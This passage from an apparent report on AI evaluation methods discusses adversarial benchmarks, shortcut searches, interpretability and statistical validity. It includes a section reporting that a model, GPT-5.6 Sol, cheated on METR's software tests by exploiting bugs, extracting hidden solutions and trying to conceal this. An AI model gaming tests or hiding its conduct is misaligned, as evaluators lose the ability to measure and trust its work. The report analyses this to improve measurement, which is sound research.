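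*Dynabench* (Kiela, Bartolo and colleagues, 2021) turned the method into a public web platform. Its first four tasks were NLI, question answering, sentiment analysis and hate speech detection. People fooled the models with 33% to 44% of their examples, depending on the task. *Dynatask* (2022) added tools for setting up benchmarks for other tasks.

### A low score that comes from the selection

Suppose a model always solves 500 of 1,000 questions, never solves 300, and gets the other 200 right half the time. Its accuracy is 60%. If a researcher asks each question once and keeps only the failures, about 400 questions remain, and the model's score on them is zero. If the researcher then asks those 400 again, the model will get about 50 right, or 12.5%, although it hasn't improved.

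Bartolo and colleagues measured a similar effect by retraining each target model on the same data from a different random starting point. On the validation questions written to fool BERT, the retrained BERT got 19.7% exactly right, while the original got 0%. A score of 20% on these questions therefore doesn't show that a new model is better than BERT.

The selection also makes comparisons between models unfair. In the invented example, a second model with 60% accuracy but different weaknesses would score well above 12.5% on the same 400 questions. Phang, Chen and colleagues (2021) studied this in *Adversarially Constructed Evaluation Sets Are More Challenging, but May Not Be Fair*, using 18 models as adversaries for the automatic filter AFLite. Stronger adversaries produced filtered sets that lowered the evaluated models' scores more. In smaller experiments on ANLI and AdversarialQA, stronger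 adversaries again generally lowered scores, but the adversary's own score fell disproportionately.

The accuracies that Nie and colleagues report for three models with the same training data show how this can change a ranking:

| Model | MNLI (%) | Round 1, against BERT (%) | Round 2, against RoBERTa (%) | Round 3, against RoBERTa (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BERT | 86.0 | 57.4 | 48.3 | 43.5 |
| XLNet | 89.6 | 67.6 | 50.7 | 48.3 |
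| RoBERTa | 91.0 | 73.8 | 48.9 | 44.4 |

RoBERTa outscores BERT by 5 points on MNLI, by 16 on the items written to fool BERT, and by only 1 on each of rounds 2 and 3, whose items were written to fool RoBERTa. XLNet, which was never a target, scores highest in both of those rounds. A developer who chose XLNet for those scores might be favoring it because no items were written to fool it.

### Does a harder test measure the right thing?

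Bowman and Dahl (2021), in *What Will it Take to Fix Benchmarking in Natural Language Understanding?*, argue that adversarial selection does not necessarily produce a valid test, one whose scores reflect the ability it is supposed to measure. One concern is that the selection removes whatever the target model already does well. Suppose an insurer's current model reads dates reliably but often gets amounts wrong. A test made from its mistakes will be mostly about amounts. A new model that is good with amounts and terrible with dates could score higher than one that is good at both but slightly weaker on amounts.

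The content of ANLI changed as its target models changed. In the samples that Nie and colleagues classified, 38% of round 1 items involved numbers, compared with 10% of round 3 items. *ANLIzing the Adversarial Natural Language Inference Dataset* (2020) predicts that writers will converge on the kinds of reasoning that are hardest for the target model. A model's scores on rounds 1 and 3 therefore reflect different mixtures of abilities, which depend partly on the weaknesses of two old models.

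A mistake by the target model also doesn't show that it used a shortcut, since it may lack a fact or be bad at arithmetic. The people who wrote ANLI's test items had to explain why they thought the model had failed. Their explanations can suggest a cue to test, but they are guesses and don't establish that the model used that cue.

### Training on the mistakes

Researchers also train models on adversarial items, hoping to remove shortcuts. Kaushik, Kiela and colleagues (2021), in *On the Efficacy of Adversarial Data Collection for Question Answering*, tested this with a randomised study in which 741 people wrote questions. They assigned each writer to fool BERT, to fool ELECTRA, or to write questions with no model involved. All writers had the same passages and base pay, and those trying to fool a model earned a bonus for each success.

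They then trained BERT, RoBERTa and ELECTRA on equal numbers of questions from the different groups. RoBERTa trained on questions that had fooled BERT did 6 to 9 points better on AdversarialQA than RoBERTa trained on ordinary questions. But on 12 other question-answering datasets, all three models typically did worse after training on the adversarial questions. The pattern was similar when they added the adversarial questions to existing data.

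Most of the loss in accuracy seems to come from keeping only the questions that fooled the model. After ordinary training, RoBERTa answered 74.4% of the study's ordinary test questions exactly right. This fell to 72.5% after training on a random sample of the questions people wrote to try to fool BERT, and to 67.9% after training only on the questions that had fooled it.

Kaushik and colleagues conclude that adversarial training data offers no clear benefit for robustness under distribution shift. That conclusion is fair if the goal is higher accuracy on the 12 datasets they tested. But their results don't show that the models relied more on shortcuts, because the 12 include SQuAD, TriviaQA, SearchQA and NaturalQuestions, which share biases that can raise the score of a model that uses shortcuts.

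### Can newer rounds fix the problems?

Kiela and colleagues accept several of these objections. They agree that relying only on adversarial items risks producing unnatural data, and recommend also using ordinary items in both training and testing. The scoring system *Dynaboard* (2021) follows this advice by combining SNLI, MNLI and ANLI for inference, and SQuAD and AdversarialQA for question answering.

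They suggest using several models of different designs together, so that the set depends less on any one target. They call the objection that future models can't take part "very valid", but expect today's models to be a reasonable substitute if those models are good enough at the task. Phang and colleagues' results give some reason to doubt this, since the choice of adversary affects which models do badly.

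The defenders' main answer to ageing is to collect another round against a newer model. This is certainly necessary, because RoBERTa, after training that included the adversarial questions, reached an F1 of 73.2 on the questions written against BiDAF, not far below the human score of 78.5. Kiela and colleagues also advise keeping the old rounds, to detect when a model has lost an ability it gained in earlier rounds.

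Repeated rounds of collection can also improve a model's performance on other tests. After four rounds of collecting hate speech examples, the final model scored 94% on HateCheck, a separate set of diagnostic tests, and the researchers report substantial improvement over the rounds. But a new round doesn't make comparisons between models fair, because its items are selected for being ones that its target model gets wrong. Collection also gets more expensive as the target improves, because fewer attempts to fool it succeed. An ANLI item cost about $1.00 to create and check, compared with $0.64 for MNLI, and Kiela and colleagues expected that expert linguists would become essential.

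### Humanity's Last Exam

The more recent *Humanity's Last Exam* (Phan, Gatti and colleagues, 2025) did collect questions from experts, though across academic subjects. Its 2,500 public questions came from nearly 1,000 contributors, mostly professors, researchers and people with graduate degrees. One question is how many paired tendons a certain small bone in a hummingbird supports.

Contributors had to try each question on several leading models before submitting it. A short-answer question went forward only if no model could solve it. A multiple-choice question went forward if the models did worse on average than random guessing, so a model could still have answered it correctly. About 13,000 of more than 70,000 attempts passed. Experts then reviewed the questions in two rounds, and the organisers kept a private set to detect overfitting to the public one.

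GPT-4o scored 2.7% at launch and o1 scored 8.0%. The highest score was 13.4%, by o3-mini on the questions without images. Phan and colleagues say that the low scores are "partially by design", because they had tried to remove every question that existing models could answer. A score of 2.7% therefore doesn't mean that GPT-4o could answer only 2.7% of the questions that experts might ask. Phan and colleagues attribute the scores above zero to random variation in the models' answers, and warn that small changes near zero are not strong evidence of progress.

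This screening also favours questions with a wrong answer key. If 2% of the 70,000 attempts had a wrong key and the models never matched it, those 1,400 would make up 11% of the 13,000 that passed. Expert review should remove many of these questions, but perhaps not all. Phan and colleagues invited corrections after the release, and they cite a 2025 analysis by Skarlinski and colleagues, *About 30% of Humanity's Last Exam chemistry/biology answers are likely wrong*.

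By September 2026, the best listed text-only score was 61.4%, up from 13.4% in early 2025. If both figures used much the same questions and grading, the rise is too large to be explained by retesting similar models. The best model now correctly answers most of the questions, despite their having been chosen because the screening models failed them. Better knowledge and reasoning probably account for much of the rise, but the questions have been public since early 2025, so memorisation could also have contributed. Comparing these results with scores on the private set would help to separate the two explanations.

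The rise in scores is very weak evidence about whether models use shortcuts. A model that hasn't learned hummingbird anatomy will fail the tendon question whether or not it uses shortcuts, so the low scores at launch were not evidence of shortcuts. The original screening also couldn't remove a cue that only a stronger, later model can exploit.

Multiple-choice options may contain such a cue, and about 24% of the questions have them. If the share is similar among questions without images, a model that used cues in the options to get every multiple-choice question right would still have earned about 37 of its 61.4 points on short answers. That limits how much the options can explain, although short-answer questions may have cues too. To check for cues, a developer could test the model on the multiple-choice questions with the question text removed, and change details in the short-answer questions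 so that the right answer changes.

### Reading a low or a high score

A low score for the target model mostly reflects how the set was made. A model that misreads one ordinary letter in 200 would score close to zero on a test made only of those misread letters. The share of attempts on which writers fooled the target is more informative, provided that other people confirmed the mistakes. But that share depends on the writers' skill, their pay and how many tries they had, and it is a poor estimate for the deployment claim (a).

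If a model was not used to select the items, a low score shows real weaknesses, provided that people can answer the questions and the answer key is correct. The low score refutes claim (c), that the model relies on no shortcut at all, only if a separate test traces a failure to a specific cue.

A high score on such a set means that a model avoids most of the mistakes that writers found in an earlier model. It supports claim (b), that the model doesn't rely on a named cue, only if the set has enough items on which that cue points to the wrong answer. It isn't evidence about cues that no writer attacked. The score is weaker evidence still if the model trained on the set, and both ANLI and AdversarialQA come with public training items.

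Questions written to fool BERT or RoBERTa are an easy test for a 2026 model. A more demanding test would have skilled writers try to fool the model itself and report every attempt, including the questions it answered correctly.

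## Looking for shortcuts that nobody has listed

People who try to fool a model may come across an unexpected shortcut, but a list of the model's mistakes isn't enough to identify the cue behind them. Counterfactual pairs and balanced sets can test a cue only if somebody has already thought of it. To find new cues, researchers search the training data for patterns, examine the model's internal states, or read the reasons it gives and the actions it takes.

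### Searching the data, then editing the cue

Wang (2021) describes an automatic search for words that strongly affect a model's decisions, which then compares the model's predictions across several collections of text to separate genuine words from spurious ones. Ravuru and Srivastava (2026), in *UNMASK*, object that this works only if at least one collection lacks the bias, which is rare when all of them were produced by the same kind of annotation. A shared bias can therefore hide a cue from both the search and an OOD test.

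Their own method, UNMASK, needs only one dataset. On MNLI it worked as follows:

1. Show GPT-4o small batches of training items without their labels, and ask for surface patterns. GPT-4o writes each pattern as a line of code that returns true or false for any item. This gave 625 candidates.
2. Repair faulty code and merge duplicates, which left 172.
3. Run the code on 5,000 training items. Keep the patterns that are significantly linked to one label in two separate parts of the data, and select the ten with the best scores.
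4. Look at items where a pattern is present but points to the wrong label. Drop the pattern if the model doesn't give that wrong label unusually often.
5. Have GPT-4o rewrite items so that the pattern disappears but the right answer stays the same. The code checks that the pattern has gone, and a second model, Qwen3-32B, checks the answer.
6. Compare the tested model's probability for the linked label before and after the rewrite. Confirm the pattern if the probability falls by more than 3 points on average and the fall is statistically significant.

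The third step measures the link with an odds ratio. Sentence B contains a negation word in 31.6% of the contradictions and about 14% of the other pairs. The odds are 0.316/0.684 for contradictions and 0.14/0.86 for the other pairs, which gives an odds ratio of 2.86. The cue is therefore available in MNLI, and the last three steps test whether a model uses it.

Ravuru and Srivastava confirmed nine of the ten patterns on BERT and six on RoBERTa. The table shows five of them.

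| Pattern | Linked label | Odds ratio | Average change on BERT (points) | Edited pairs | Confirmed on |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A and B share more than two words | entailment | 3.49 | −15.0 | 106 | both |
| B is over 1.5 times as long as A | neutral | 3.26 | −11.1 | 93 | both |
| Negation word in B | contradiction | 2.86 | −7.9 | 421 | both |
| *and*, *but* or *however* in A; *never* or *always* in B | contradiction | 3.35 | −6.7 | 75 | BERT |
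| *always*, *all* or *every* in A; *never*, *none* or *no* in B | contradiction | 10.01 | −7.4 | 27 | neither |

All ten patterns had passed the fourth step on both models, so without the edits a researcher would have concluded that RoBERTa relied on all ten, including four that the final test didn't confirm.

The search found word overlap and negation, the two best-known cues in MNLI, without anyone specifying them in advance. But papers on MNLI's biases had been public for years, and GPT-4o's training data probably included descriptions of both cues. Finding them again is therefore weak evidence that the method would find a cue that nobody has described.

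### What the edits can and cannot confirm

The pattern in the last row has by far the highest odds ratio, and Ravuru and Srivastava use it to argue that a strong link in the data doesn't guarantee that a model uses it. The general point is right, but this is a poor example. Removing the pattern changed BERT's probability by about as much as removing negation words did, and the test had only 27 pairs instead of 421. The researchers calculated that a test of that size would detect such an effect only 34% of the time. They still lean towards the view that the models don't use the pattern, but it would be safer to call the result undecided.

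The confirmed patterns have a different problem, which is that some of the edits may have changed the right answer. A reviewer checked 50 of the edited MNLI pairs and found that 45 clearly kept the right answer. In the other five, the meaning had shifted slightly, for example from *never* to *rarely*. If B no longer contradicts A, a model that processes both sentences correctly should also give a lower probability to contradiction. In an extreme case, that probability might fall from 95% to 5% on a tenth of the pairs, which would lower the average by 9 points, more than the 7.9 points measured for negation words. Slight shifts in meaning should have a smaller effect, but they could account for part of the measured fall.

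A developer can check for this by also making rewrites of similar size that keep the pattern. If the model's probability falls about as much after those rewrites, the pattern isn't the reason for the drop. When an item contained several of the patterns, GPT-4o removed them together, so the figure for each pattern is also an upper limit on the effect of that pattern alone.

On CivilComments, the set of toxic and non-toxic comments, the search produced ten patterns, six of which involved words for religious, racial or other groups. A simpler method, which ranked single words by their link to the label, produced only insults. Both models depended on all ten patterns. Words such as *idiot* and *stupid* mattered most, and removing them lowered BERT's probability of "toxic" by 67 points.

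Someone still has to decide whether that dependence is a shortcut. An insult is often what makes a comment toxic, so a good classifier should use it. But if the comment is just as hostile without the insult and the model no longer flags it, the model is using a rule that fails on valid items.

On two sets of film reviews, UNMASK confirmed none of the 13 patterns it could test. Ravuru and Srivastava expected this, because almost all the patterns were lists of words such as *terrible* and *superb*, which express what the task measures. Models for film reviews can still have shortcuts. Zhang, Setty and colleagues (2024), in *DISCO*, used a different search on one of the same datasets, SST-2, and found that a BERT model treated the words *in its* as a sign of a positive review.

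DISCO collects word sequences that occur often in the training data and are associated with one prediction. It then inserts each sequence into texts on which the model is undecided, and keeps the sequence if the model then makes that prediction. These texts are often garbled ("with rare birds in its with the shipping news before it"), so a model may react to them differently than it would to ordinary reviews.

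DISCO looks only for sequences of words, and UNMASK only for patterns that fit in a line of code, so they miss most cues of topic and style. OODSelect, which finds groups of items where better models do worse, could pick out items affected by such a cue, but it wouldn't identify the cue.

### Looking inside the model

A cue that is hard to write as code must still affect the model's internal states, the lists of numbers it computes between the input and the answer. Researchers can test what a state does with an interchange intervention. They copy the state the model computed for one input into its processing of another, then check whether the answer changes as the intended rule predicts.

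Suppose a model can add three numbers, and a researcher thinks it adds the first two and holds the subtotal in a particular internal state. She runs it on 2 + 3 + 4 and on 5 + 1 + 7, then copies that state from the second run into the first. If she is right, the subtotal changes from 5 to 6 and the answer from 9 to 10. If the answer stays at 9, the state probably doesn't hold the subtotal, or the model has another way to compute the answer. If the answer becomes 13, which is the answer to the second sum, the state holds more than the subtotal.

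One success could be luck, especially if she has tried thousands of states, so she should use some pairs of sums to choose the state and others to test it. She also needs a guess about the rule before she starts. If the model uses a shortcut that she hasn't thought of, the intervention can show that her guess is wrong, but not what the model does instead.

A language model can get arithmetic right without using the method taught in school. *Arithmetic Without Algorithms* (2024) concludes that language models do arithmetic with a "bag of heuristics", many small rules that each apply to some inputs or results. The paper assigns these rules to individual neurons, the small units of a network. For example, one neuron responds to results from 4 to 6, and the numbers it makes most likely include 5, 05 and 005, but also 948 and 891.

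Rough rules can still add up to an exact answer. If one neuron raises the scores of answers from 60 to 69 and another raises the scores of answers that end in 3, together they raise the score of 63 the most, although neither computes the sum. This is a shortcut only if the combination fails on some valid sums, perhaps those with longer numbers. Finding such rules inside a model suggests which sums might fail, but a researcher still has to test them.

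In *Short-circuiting Shortcuts*, Eshuijs, Wang and Fokkens (2025) looked inside models for a shortcut they controlled, using actors' names in film reviews, whose effect on the outcome they knew. They identified attention heads that focus on those names. Attention heads are the parts of a network that pass information from one word's position to another's. Knowing the cue in advance let them check the result, but also made the task easier than finding an unknown cue.

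*ConceptARC at Scale* (Mondorf, Deliège and colleagues, 2026) examined how recent reasoning models represent ARC-style puzzles, in which a solver has to work out how one coloured grid turns into another. The puzzles belong to 16 groups, each built around a concept such as *inside and outside*. In the models' internal states, the puzzles clustered mainly by operation, such as recolouring or moving an object, and less by concept. This shows what information the states contain, but showing that the models use it to solve the puzzles would require an intervention.

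Mondorf and colleagues tested models such as Qwen3.5-27B and GPT-OSS-120B because anyone can download them and repeat the work. Outsiders usually can't read or change the internal states of the leading commercial models, so they depend on the companies to run such tests or grant access.

### Reading the rules a model gives

Outsiders can ask any model to explain its answer. Beger, Yi and colleagues (2025), in *Distinguishing Performance From Competence in Evaluations of Humanlike Abstract Reasoning*, did this with ConceptARC, the older puzzle set that Mondorf and colleagues expanded. They gave three models 480 puzzles as text, with a digit for each colour, and asked for the finished grid and the rule behind it. They then classed each rule as the one the designers intended, a different rule that fitted the examples, or wrong.

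| | Correct grids (%) | Correct grids with an unintended or wrong rule (%) |
|---|---|---|
| o3 | 75.6 | 27 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 60.4 | 28 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 55.0 | 19 |
| People | 73.0 | 7 |

o3 is slightly more accurate than people, but in one puzzle about position, its rule relied on which colour had the largest digit, although the digits were arbitrary labels. In another puzzle, the solver had to find the bottom shape in an overlapping stack, and Claude chose the colour that filled the smallest share of its own bounding box. That rule fits all the examples and would also work on the puzzle's other test grids, so no accuracy score on the puzzle could have revealed it.

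The comparison with people is less fair than it looks, because they saw pictures and so had no digits to exploit. Also, about 19% of their rules for correct grids were missing or too unclear to classify. Excluding these raises their figure from 7% to 9%, still far below the models'.

The score can also understate how well a model reasons. When o3 received the puzzles as images and could use software tools, it gave the intended rule for 40.0% of them but the right grid for only 29.2%. Many of its mistakes came from misreading the image, such as getting the grid's size wrong.

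All of this assumes that the model used the rule it stated. Beger and colleagues acknowledge that nothing guarantees this, but they found that the rule matched the model's own grid in 92% to 98% of the text puzzles they could assess. In the rest, the stated rule can't fully explain how the model produced the grid. Even a match is only modest evidence, because different rules often give the same grid, and a model could find the answer another way and then write a rule to fit it. When the researchers ran 48 of the puzzles three times, the stated rule fell into the same category every time for only 54–56% of them.

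It is therefore best to treat a stated rule as a candidate cue and test it, like the patterns that GPT-4o proposed. If o3 claims to use the largest digit, a researcher can change which digit stands for each colour throughout the puzzle. A solver that uses position will still give the same picture, while one that uses the digits may not. Beger and colleagues report preliminary experiments on ARC-AGI-1 and ARC-AGI-2 that suggest models are overfitted to the usual digits.

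More test grids for each puzzle also help, since a rule that fits by accident is likely to fail on one of them. Mondorf and colleagues used ten per puzzle. Qwen3.5-27B got 63% of the individual grids right, but every model got all ten right on fewer than 24% of the puzzles. Occasional mistakes in applying a correct rule could explain part of this gap, since one wrong grid is enough to fail a puzzle.

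A developer can test whether written reasoning leaves something out by adding a cue to the prompt and checking whether it appears in the reasoning. Suppose adding a user's wrong opinion changes 15 answers out of 100, and the opinion appears in the reasoning for only six of those 15. The reasoning then omits something that changed the answer in up to nine cases. The developer should also rerun the questions without the opinion to measure how often answers change anyway. Written reasoning can therefore suggest shortcuts to test, but a cue's absence from it is weak evidence that the cue had no effect.

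### Reading what a model does

A model's actions during a long task can reveal a shortcut that the final result does not show. In June, METR (2026), a non-profit group that tests AI models, tried to measure the time horizon of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, which is the time a skilled person would need for a task that the model has a 50% chance of completing. But METR detected more cheating than in any other public model it had tested with the same basic software. The Decoder's *OpenAI's new flagship model GPT-5.6 Sol cheats on software tests* describes how the model exploited bugs in the test environment and extracted hidden solutions.

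The estimate then depended on how METR scored those attempts, as R&D World reports:

| Attempts with cheating | Estimated time horizon |
|---|---|
| count as failures (METR's usual rule) | 11.3 hours |
| are left out | 71 hours (range 13 to 11,400) |
| count as successes | over 270 hours |

METR doesn't regard any of these as a robust measurement. Counting the attempts as failures ignores that the model might have been able to do some of the tasks honestly. Leaving them out removes data from some of the most informative tasks, as Transformer's *GPT-5.6 cheats so much its testers couldn’t measure it* points out. Counting them as successes credits the model with work it didn't do.

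Extracting a hidden solution is a shortcut, much like answering "contradiction" whenever B contains *not*. It passes this test but fails on a task with no solution to extract. A score that records only whether the tests passed would count it as a success. METR could distinguish it from real problem-solving because it examined the attempts, and it also had access to the model's unedited reasoning.

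However, METR could exclude only the cheating it detected. The Decoder reports that the model tried to hide its cheating, so some attempts may have gone undetected. Those would count as successes under all three rules, so even 11.3 hours could be too high. The reported concealment is also a reason not to rely on a model's own account of its work. OpenAI had to approve METR's post before publication, but the published findings are still unflattering.

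### When a search finds nothing

A failed search may mean that the model uses no shortcut, or that the method can't find the one it uses. To tell these apart, researchers can plant shortcuts in a model's training data and see how many the method finds.

Zhang and colleagues tested DISCO by putting meaningless phrases at the start of training texts, such as "acceptable retrieval conditional" for negative film reviews. They varied how many texts contained a phrase (20% or 80%) and how often the phrase appeared with its label (60% or 90%). When both figures were high, DISCO found all the planted phrases on three of the four datasets but missed some on SST-2. Phrases closely tied to a label were easier to find than phrases that were merely common.

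This is good evidence about short, fixed phrases, which DISCO searches for, but it doesn't show much about whether the method would detect a model's reliance on length or tone. Failing to find a planted shortcut counts against a method only if the model learned that shortcut, which researchers can check by adding the phrase to untouched test items.

The success rate on planted shortcuts determines how much a failed search should change anyone's mind. Let $p$ be the probability, before the search, that the model relies on a shortcut of a certain kind, and $s$ the chance that the method would find it. If the search finds nothing, the probability becomes

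$$\frac{p(1-s)}{p(1-s) + (1-p)}.$$

Suppose there is a 50% chance that a model uses an unlisted shortcut, and a search finds none. That probability falls only to 41% if the search method finds 30% of such shortcuts, and to 9% if it finds 90%. A developer who has never tested the method doesn't know which figure applies.

A few planted shortcuts aren't enough to establish a high success rate. If a method finds ten out of ten, its true rate could still be as low as about 74% (at 95% confidence). At that rate, a failed search would lower the probability that a shortcut exists from 50% to about 21%. The calculation also assumes that real shortcuts are as easy to find as planted ones, which is optimistic if the planted ones are odd phrases that occur nowhere else.

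For a large language model that answers from a prompt, a developer could fine-tune several copies, plant a different shortcut in each, and give them to someone who doesn't know what to look for. The cues should be of kinds that matter in use, such as the length of a letter or the politeness of its writer. Each pairing of cue and answer should also be new, so that a model like GPT-4o can't propose it merely because it appeared in its training data.

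## Judging a claim that a model does not rely on shortcuts

A search that finds no shortcut is good evidence only if it would probably have found one if it existed. Similarly, passing a test supports the claim that a model doesn't use a shortcut only if a model that does use it would probably have failed.

### How much a pass should count

Suppose a developer thinks that a model is equally likely to be robust to a cue or to rely on it. She tests it on a dataset that shares the bias of the training data. A robust model would pass with probability 0.95 and a reliant one with probability 0.90. If the model passes, Bayes' theorem gives the probability that it is robust:

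$$\frac{0.5 \times 0.95}{0.5 \times 0.95 + 0.5 \times 0.90} \approx 0.51.$$

She has learned almost nothing. If she instead uses items on which the cue points to the wrong answer, a model that relies on the cue might have only a 5% chance of passing. A pass would then raise the probability of robustness to 95%.

| Test | Robust model passes | Reliant model passes | Probability of robustness after a pass | After a fail |
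|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shares the bias | 0.95 | 0.90 | 51% | 33% |
| Cue points to the wrong answer | 0.95 | 0.05 | 95% | 5% |

Passing ten tests that share the bias would raise the probability to only 63%, even if the results were independent. The probability also depends on the starting estimate. A developer who initially gives the model only a 10% chance of being robust should raise that to 68% after it passes the better test.

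An evaluator can estimate the probability that a model will pass a test before running it. On 1,000 items like those in the invented OOD test, model M, which relied on a shortcut, and model N, which ignored it, would both almost certainly reach a pass mark of 80%. If the shortcut solved only 20% of the items, M would almost certainly fail, while N would still pass. For a real test, the evaluator could train several copies of a model to rely on the shortcut and count how many pass.

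### Severe testing

The philosopher Deborah Mayo has built a general account of evidence on this rule. According to Mayo and Spanos (2006), in *Severe Testing as a Basic Concept in a Neyman–Pearson Philosophy of Induction*, a hypothesis passes a severe test if it meets two conditions:

- The data agree with the hypothesis.
- If the hypothesis were false, the test would very probably have produced a result that agreed with it less well.

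They give the example of a student who scores very high on a challenging exam. The score is good evidence that she has mastered the material if someone who hadn't would be very unlikely to score so high. The same exam may be a much weaker test of a language model, which could have memorised the questions or learned to exploit the answer options.

The idea of severe tests comes from Karl Popper, who thought that passing them only showed how a hypothesis had performed in the past. Mayo and Spanos think that passing such a test can justify an inference, as long as the test has low error rates.

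Severity differs from the probabilities in the table. *Severe Testing* (Mayo, 2025) stresses that severity measures how well a test has probed a claim, not how probable the claim is. A pass on the dataset that shares the bias has a severity of only 0.10, because a model that relies on the shortcut would have failed just 10% of the time. The probability that the model is robust is still 51% after the pass, but it was already 50% before the test.

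Mayo uses this difference to criticise Bayes factors, which compare how probable the data are under two hypotheses. A pass on the better test has a Bayes factor of 0.95/0.05, or 19. Suppose the developer writes 20 versions of that test and reports only one that the model passes. If the results are independent, a model that relies on the shortcut has a 64% chance of passing at least one version, so applying the factor of 19 to the reported pass would badly mislead the reader. A Bayesian can reply that the calculation should include the other 19 results. On either view, the reader needs to know how many tests the developer ran.

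Comparing only two hypotheses can also mislead. Mayo discusses an example in which seeing one white swan refutes "all swans are black" but is a poor test of "90% of swans are white", because many other percentages remain possible. Similarly, a test that rules out heavy reliance on a cue may not rule out moderate reliance.

A developer should say how much reliance her test could have detected. Suppose she uses 500 items on which *not* points to the right answer and 500 comparable items on which it points to the wrong one. The model gets about 85% right on both, with a gap of 1 point. The gap would vary by chance with a standard deviation of about 2.3 points. If the model's true reliance were 5 points, the gap would have been larger than 1 point about 96% of the time, so the claim that reliance is below 5 points has passed a severe test. The test was not severe for the claim that reliance is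 below 2 points, because a model with a reliance of 2 points would have shown a gap larger than 1 point only 67% of the time.

### What zero failures can establish

A model that makes no mistakes on a test may still make some in use. If its true failure rate is $p$, it gets through $n$ independent items without a failure with probability $(1-p)^n$. Setting this to 0.05 and solving for $p$ gives approximately

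$$p = \frac{3}{n}.$$

If a model reads 300 letters without a mistake, we can be 95% confident that its failure rate on such letters is below 1%. To be equally confident that the rate is below 0.1%, we would need it to read 3,000 without a mistake.

The items have to be independent. If the developer words each of 30 letters in ten ways, she has 300 prompts, but the limit may be closer to 10% than to 1%. She also has to notice the failures. Medical researchers use the same formula for side effects. *Systematic reviews of adverse effects* warns that detecting no events doesn't show that a treatment is harmless, and recommends asking how thorough the detection methods were. If a grader catches only half of a model's wrong dates, 300 letters without a detected mistake give a limit of 2%.

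Establishing a very low failure rate takes a lot of testing. *Measuring Five-Nines Reliability* (2026) reports no failures for Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite on five question templates within a budget of 100,000 evaluations. Even if all of those evaluations were independent, the upper limit on the failure rate would be 0.003%, while "five nines" (99.999% reliability) allows only 0.001%. Showing five-nines reliability would take about 300,000 items without a failure. According to the paper, systematic failures may emerge with a larger budget.

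The limit applies only to the population that supplied the items. If the developer knows how her test differs from deployment, she can correct for the difference by weighting each item by its probability in deployment divided by its probability in the test. Suppose long letters make up half of her test but only 10% of the insurer's mail, and the model fails on 4% of long letters and 1% of short ones. Its failure rate is 2.5% in the test and 1.3% after weighting. *Controlling the Probability of Unknown Unknowns in Pre-Deployment Testing of AI Systems* (2026) uses this kind of correction in a method for limiting the probability of failures that testers have not yet seen. But weighting can't correct for kinds of letters that the test couldn't have included.

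Even a small unknown difference between the old and new items can invalidate a guarantee. *Confidence Is Not a Promise* (2026) examines statistical rules that guarantee a certain level of reliability as long as new items come from the same source as the old ones. One rule should have fallen short of its 99% guarantee in at most 5% of random draws, but it fell short in 30% when the items came from a different part of the data.

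No number of tests can prove claim (c), that a model relies on no shortcut at all, because a shortcut may have given the right answer on every item so far. For two centuries, Newton's theory of gravity passed tests on which general relativity predicts almost the same results, so those tests could not have revealed where Newton was wrong. A developer can severely test for a particular shortcut, but not for every possible one at once.

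### Does the score measure robustness?

A test has construct validity if it measures what its users say it measures. An inference dataset could give a precise estimate of accuracy and still lack construct validity as a test of robustness, because a model can score well by using a shortcut.

Many benchmark papers give little evidence of construct validity. In *Measuring what Matters*, Bean, Kearns and colleagues (2025) had 29 experts review 445 papers that introduced language model benchmarks. About 78% defined what they were measuring, but 47.8% of those definitions were contested. Only 16.0% used statistical tests or estimates of uncertainty to compare results, and 53.4% offered evidence of construct validity. The last figure is generous, because even a suggestion that the design captured users' intentions better could count as evidence.

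These percentages are rough. Reviewers coded a sample of 46 papers twice, and their agreement averaged 0.52 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. The review also covered only papers from leading conferences, so it may have missed many benchmarks that companies publish themselves.

Bean and colleagues give an example that resembles a shared bias. Students take AIME, a mathematics exam, without calculators, so its questions use numbers chosen to keep the arithmetic simple. A model's score on AIME therefore wouldn't predict how it does with larger numbers. A second exam without calculators would probably have the same fault, even if its questions were very different.

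Salaudeen, Reuel and colleagues (2025), in *Measurement to Meaning*, offer a framework for deciding what evidence a claim needs. They distinguish a criterion, which we can measure directly, from a construct, such as mathematical reasoning, which we can't. The greater the distance between the measurement and the claim, the more evidence the claim needs. They list five kinds of validity:

- *Content*: does the test cover the relevant cases?
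- *Criterion*: do its scores predict a later outcome or agree with an accepted standard?
- *Construct*: does it measure the intended ability and only that?
- *External*: do the results hold in other settings?
- *Consequential*: what happens when people use the test to make decisions?

They apply this to GPQA, a set of graduate-level science questions. A high score is reasonable evidence that a model can answer multiple-choice questions of this kind, though the set may leave out some topics, but much weaker evidence of general reasoning. The same test can support one conclusion and not another. They quote the psychologists Cronbach and Meehl, who wrote in 1955, "One does not validate a test, but only a principle for making inferences."

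In these terms, the deployment claim and the named-cue claim are about criteria, because we can measure accuracy on the insurer's letters and the drop in accuracy when a cue fails. The no-shortcut claim is about a construct. A test of this claim should agree with other measures of shortcut reliance and should not simply rank models by general ability. TriviaQA's ranking of SQuAD models agreed well with their measured reliance on shortcuts, but general ability may explain part of that agreement.

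### Working through a claim

In a hypothetical example, a developer wants to sell an insurer a large language model that answers from a prompt. The insurer would use it to check whether a letter (sentence A) supports a statement in the customer's file (sentence B). The claim to be judged is "this model is robust at inference because it scores 90% on a second dataset". Crowdworkers wrote that second dataset under much the same instructions as those used for MNLI.

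Stanford HAI's *Validating Claims About AI* (2025), a guide for policymakers, reduces the framework to three questions: what is the claim, what did the test cover, and do the two match? "Robust at inference" is too vague to test, so the developer replaces it with two claims: that accuracy will hold on the insurer's letters, and that the model does not rely on the word *not* in sentence B. She then drops the second claim because she couldn't establish it.

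She can infer little about either from the 90% score, because the second dataset contains no letters and an older model known to rely on *not* scores 88% on it. She therefore lists other explanations for the score, and other reasons it might not carry over to the insurer, and picks a test for each. The results are invented.

| Rival explanation or doubt | Test | Result | Strongest conclusion |
|---|---|---|---|
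| The model memorised the items | 400 fresh items in the same style | 89% right | Memorisation probably added no more than about 4 points, if the new items are equally hard |
| It ignores sentence A | Pairs of items with the same B, where a change in A changes the answer | Both items right in 84% of pairs | The model used A in at least 84% of the pairs |
| It relies on *not* | 1,000 items, divided equally among the four combinations of cue and answer | *Not* raises the rate of contradiction answers by 4 points | The effect is small, probably 1 to 7 points, but not zero |
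| It uses a cue that nobody has listed | A search that finds 60% of planted shortcuts | No shortcut found | If the probability of such a shortcut was 50%, it is now about 29% |
| The insurer's letters are different | 500 letters chosen at random, each with a statement to check | 91% right | Accuracy on letters like these is probably 88% to 94% |

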